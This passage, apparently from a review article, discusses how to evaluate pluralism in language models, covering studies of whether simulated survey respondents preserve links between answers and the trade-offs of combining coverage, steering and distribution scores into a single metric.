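| | Both | Wage only | Rent cap only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Model | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% |

Half the people support each policy, and so do half of the model's simulated respondents, so the total variation distance is zero on both questions. But the correlation between the two answers is +0.6 among people and −0.6 among the simulated respondents. Someone using the model to estimate support for a package of both policies would get 10% instead of 40%. If the two questions are treated as one question with four options, the total variation distance between the two rows of the table is 0.6.

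The earlier example of two groups also works when each group is made up of people who gave the same answer to another question. No list of demographic groups would include such groups. Among people who support a higher minimum wage, 80% also support the rent cap, compared with 20% of those who oppose a higher minimum wage. The model reverses these figures.

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested whether models preserve such patterns. (A marginal distribution is the distribution of answers to one question taken alone.) They used 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups: men, women, two age groups, liberals, conservatives, Germans, Americans, Latin Americans and people from the Middle East. They compared two ways of steering Phi-3 Mini, a small model. The first was persona prompting, which told the model to answer as a member of the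 group. The second was OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the same model already fine-tuned on posts from matching Reddit communities, such as one where people put questions to Germans. A team including one of the researchers had done that fine-tuning. Each version answered every question 500 times, with the order of the options reversed in half the runs.

On single questions, fine-tuning did better than persona prompting. It brought the model closer to all ten groups, while persona prompting did so for every group except liberals. Fine-tuning also gave the larger improvement for eight of the ten groups. The difference was modest, with an average distance of 0.198 for fine-tuning and 0.219 for personas on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned models' answers often varied more than real people's, while the personas' answers varied much less.

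Williams and colleagues calculated each group's mean answer to every question with ordered options, then correlated each pair of questions across the ten groups. These correlations show, for example, whether groups that care more about religion also trust the army more. The researchers did this for the survey and for each method, then compared the resulting sets of correlations by whether the same pairs of questions had high and low correlations and by the typical size of the error. They repeated the analysis with the questions merged into 12 topics.

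| Compared with the survey | Similarity of pattern, questions | Typical error, questions | Similarity of pattern, topics | Typical error, topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 | 0.718 |
| Persona prompting | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 | 0.676 |
| Survey with group means shuffled | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 | 0.914 |
| One half of the survey against the other | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 | 0.011 |

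Persona prompting reproduced the pattern of links between questions better than fine-tuning did, although it was worse on single questions. Williams and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned versions drifted apart because each group has its own, while the personas all come from one model. The reversal is only partial, because fine-tuning had the smaller typical error at the level of questions. The more important result is that both methods were far from the survey. A pattern similarity of 0.158 is much closer to the shuffled data than to the real data.

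Each correlation rests on only ten group means. The near-perfect agreement between halves of the survey shows that those means are precise, but not that ten other groups would give the same correlations. The analysis also can't test the kind of link between individuals' views in the wage and rent example, because support for both policies may be high in the same groups without coming from the same people. Phi-3 Mini was also very sensitive to format. Reversing the options shifted its mean answer by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so larger models may do better.

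Data on individuals show a similar conflict between the two goals. Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, fine-tuned two models on the European Social Survey and on TALIS, an international survey of teachers. One version learned to answer each question alone. Another answered the questions in sequence, with its earlier answers as context. A third method generated many complete questionnaires, then reweighted them until the shares on every question matched the first version's predictions. This method keeps the links between answers because it never changes an answer within a questionnaire.

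The table shows results for Qwen3.5 9B on countries that weren't in the training data. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently a person answers related questions. It is close to zero if the answers are independent and close to one if they nearly always agree.

| Survey | Method | Divergence on single questions | Divergence on sets of related answers | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
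| European Social Survey | One question at a time | 0.014 | 0.039 | 0.493 |
| European Social Survey | In sequence | 0.045 | 0.049 | 0.089 |
| European Social Survey | Adjusted questionnaires | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.028 |
| TALIS | One question at a time | 0.012 | 0.150 | 0.772 |
| TALIS | In sequence | 0.015 | 0.034 | 0.076 |
| TALIS | Adjusted questionnaires | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

The version that answered one question at a time does very well on single questions, but its answers on TALIS had almost none of the consistency found in real teachers' answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that answering in sequence captures the links between answers better but does somewhat worse on single questions. The results for alpha support this conclusion. The divergence on sets of related answers supports it only for TALIS, since on the European Social Survey the sequential version was worse on that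 measure in every test with both models. Because that divergence also includes errors on single questions, which can outweigh better links, a separate measure of the links is needed alongside it, such as alpha or the correlations themselves.

Simulated answers can also be too consistent with one another. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in a 68-item questionnaire about work. The models' answers were more coherent and less varied than the employees'. They also produced significant indirect effects, in which one factor influences another through a third, on four of seven paths where the human data showed none. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites a similar finding by Shi and Haupt, whose simulated philosophers' views were too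 strongly correlated across questions. A simulation in which the same people hold every conservative opinion would make this error even if it got the share of support for each opinion right.

### One pluralism score or three

A single pluralism score gives developers a rule for choosing which of dozens of versions of a model to keep. Publishing the formula in advance also prevents a company from advertising only the measure on which its model did best. Anyone who picks a model by looking at separate scores for coverage, steering and distributions is weighing them anyway, and a formula at least makes the weights visible.

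The main objection is that a strength in one kind of pluralism doesn't make up for a weakness in another. The three models in the car-free streets example each pass one test and fail two, so averaging the results gives each a score of one-third. A user who needs a model that respects the priority of limited mobility can't tell from this score that only one will.

The scores also have different scales, so the ranking of models can depend on whether an evaluator rescales them before averaging. Suppose model X has a coverage of 0.42 and an alignment with survey answers of 0.80, while model Y has 0.35 and 0.90. Y has the higher plain average, 0.625 to 0.61. If the models in the benchmark range from 0.35 to 0.42 in coverage and from 0.70 to 0.95 in alignment, and the evaluator rescales each measure so that the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1, X has the higher average, 0.70 to 0.40. Adding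 one model with very low coverage could reverse the order again, because it would widen the coverage range and shrink the rescaled gap between X and Y.

Five models appear in both OvertonBench and SimBench, which measures how well models predict the distribution of people's answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads SimBench by about six points but has the lowest OvertonScore of the five. DeepSeek V3 has the highest OvertonScore but comes fourth on SimBench. A combined score could put either model first, depending on the weight given to each benchmark. The rank correlation between the two benchmarks for these models is −0.4, but this is not evidence of a real conflict, because there are only five models and their OvertonScores are close together.

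Modular Pluralism and VITAL come closest to measuring all three kinds of pluralism on the same systems. Wu and Bodhwani classify both under steering towards subgroups and under matching the answer distributions of countries. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that, for Overton pluralism, both check answers against a fixed list of values rather than the views people hold. Averaging the three tests would therefore mix subgroups, countries and a list of values, making it hard to say whose disagreement the result describes. A better study would ask the same models the same questions and use one group of people as the reference for all three scores.

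In a study of simulated survey respondents, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė merged six measures, including answer distributions, correlations and demographic effects, into one similarity score. They fixed the weights before running any model, which ruled out choosing them to suit the results. The best model scored 0.81, but interpreting that number required several baselines and separate tests. The real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89, and a statistical simulation with no language model in it scored 0.82. A simple classifier could also tell every model's answers from the human ones, usually with almost no errors.

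The case for separate scores is stronger for pluralism because the three targets describe different behaviour and may call for different answers to the same question. A developer who needs to choose one model can set a minimum for each score that matters to the product and rank only the models that pass. For a chatbot that explains public controversies, the developer might set a minimum for steering and rank by coverage. For a tool that simulates surveys, the developer could ignore coverage within a single answer but would need minimums for both the distributions and the links between answers.
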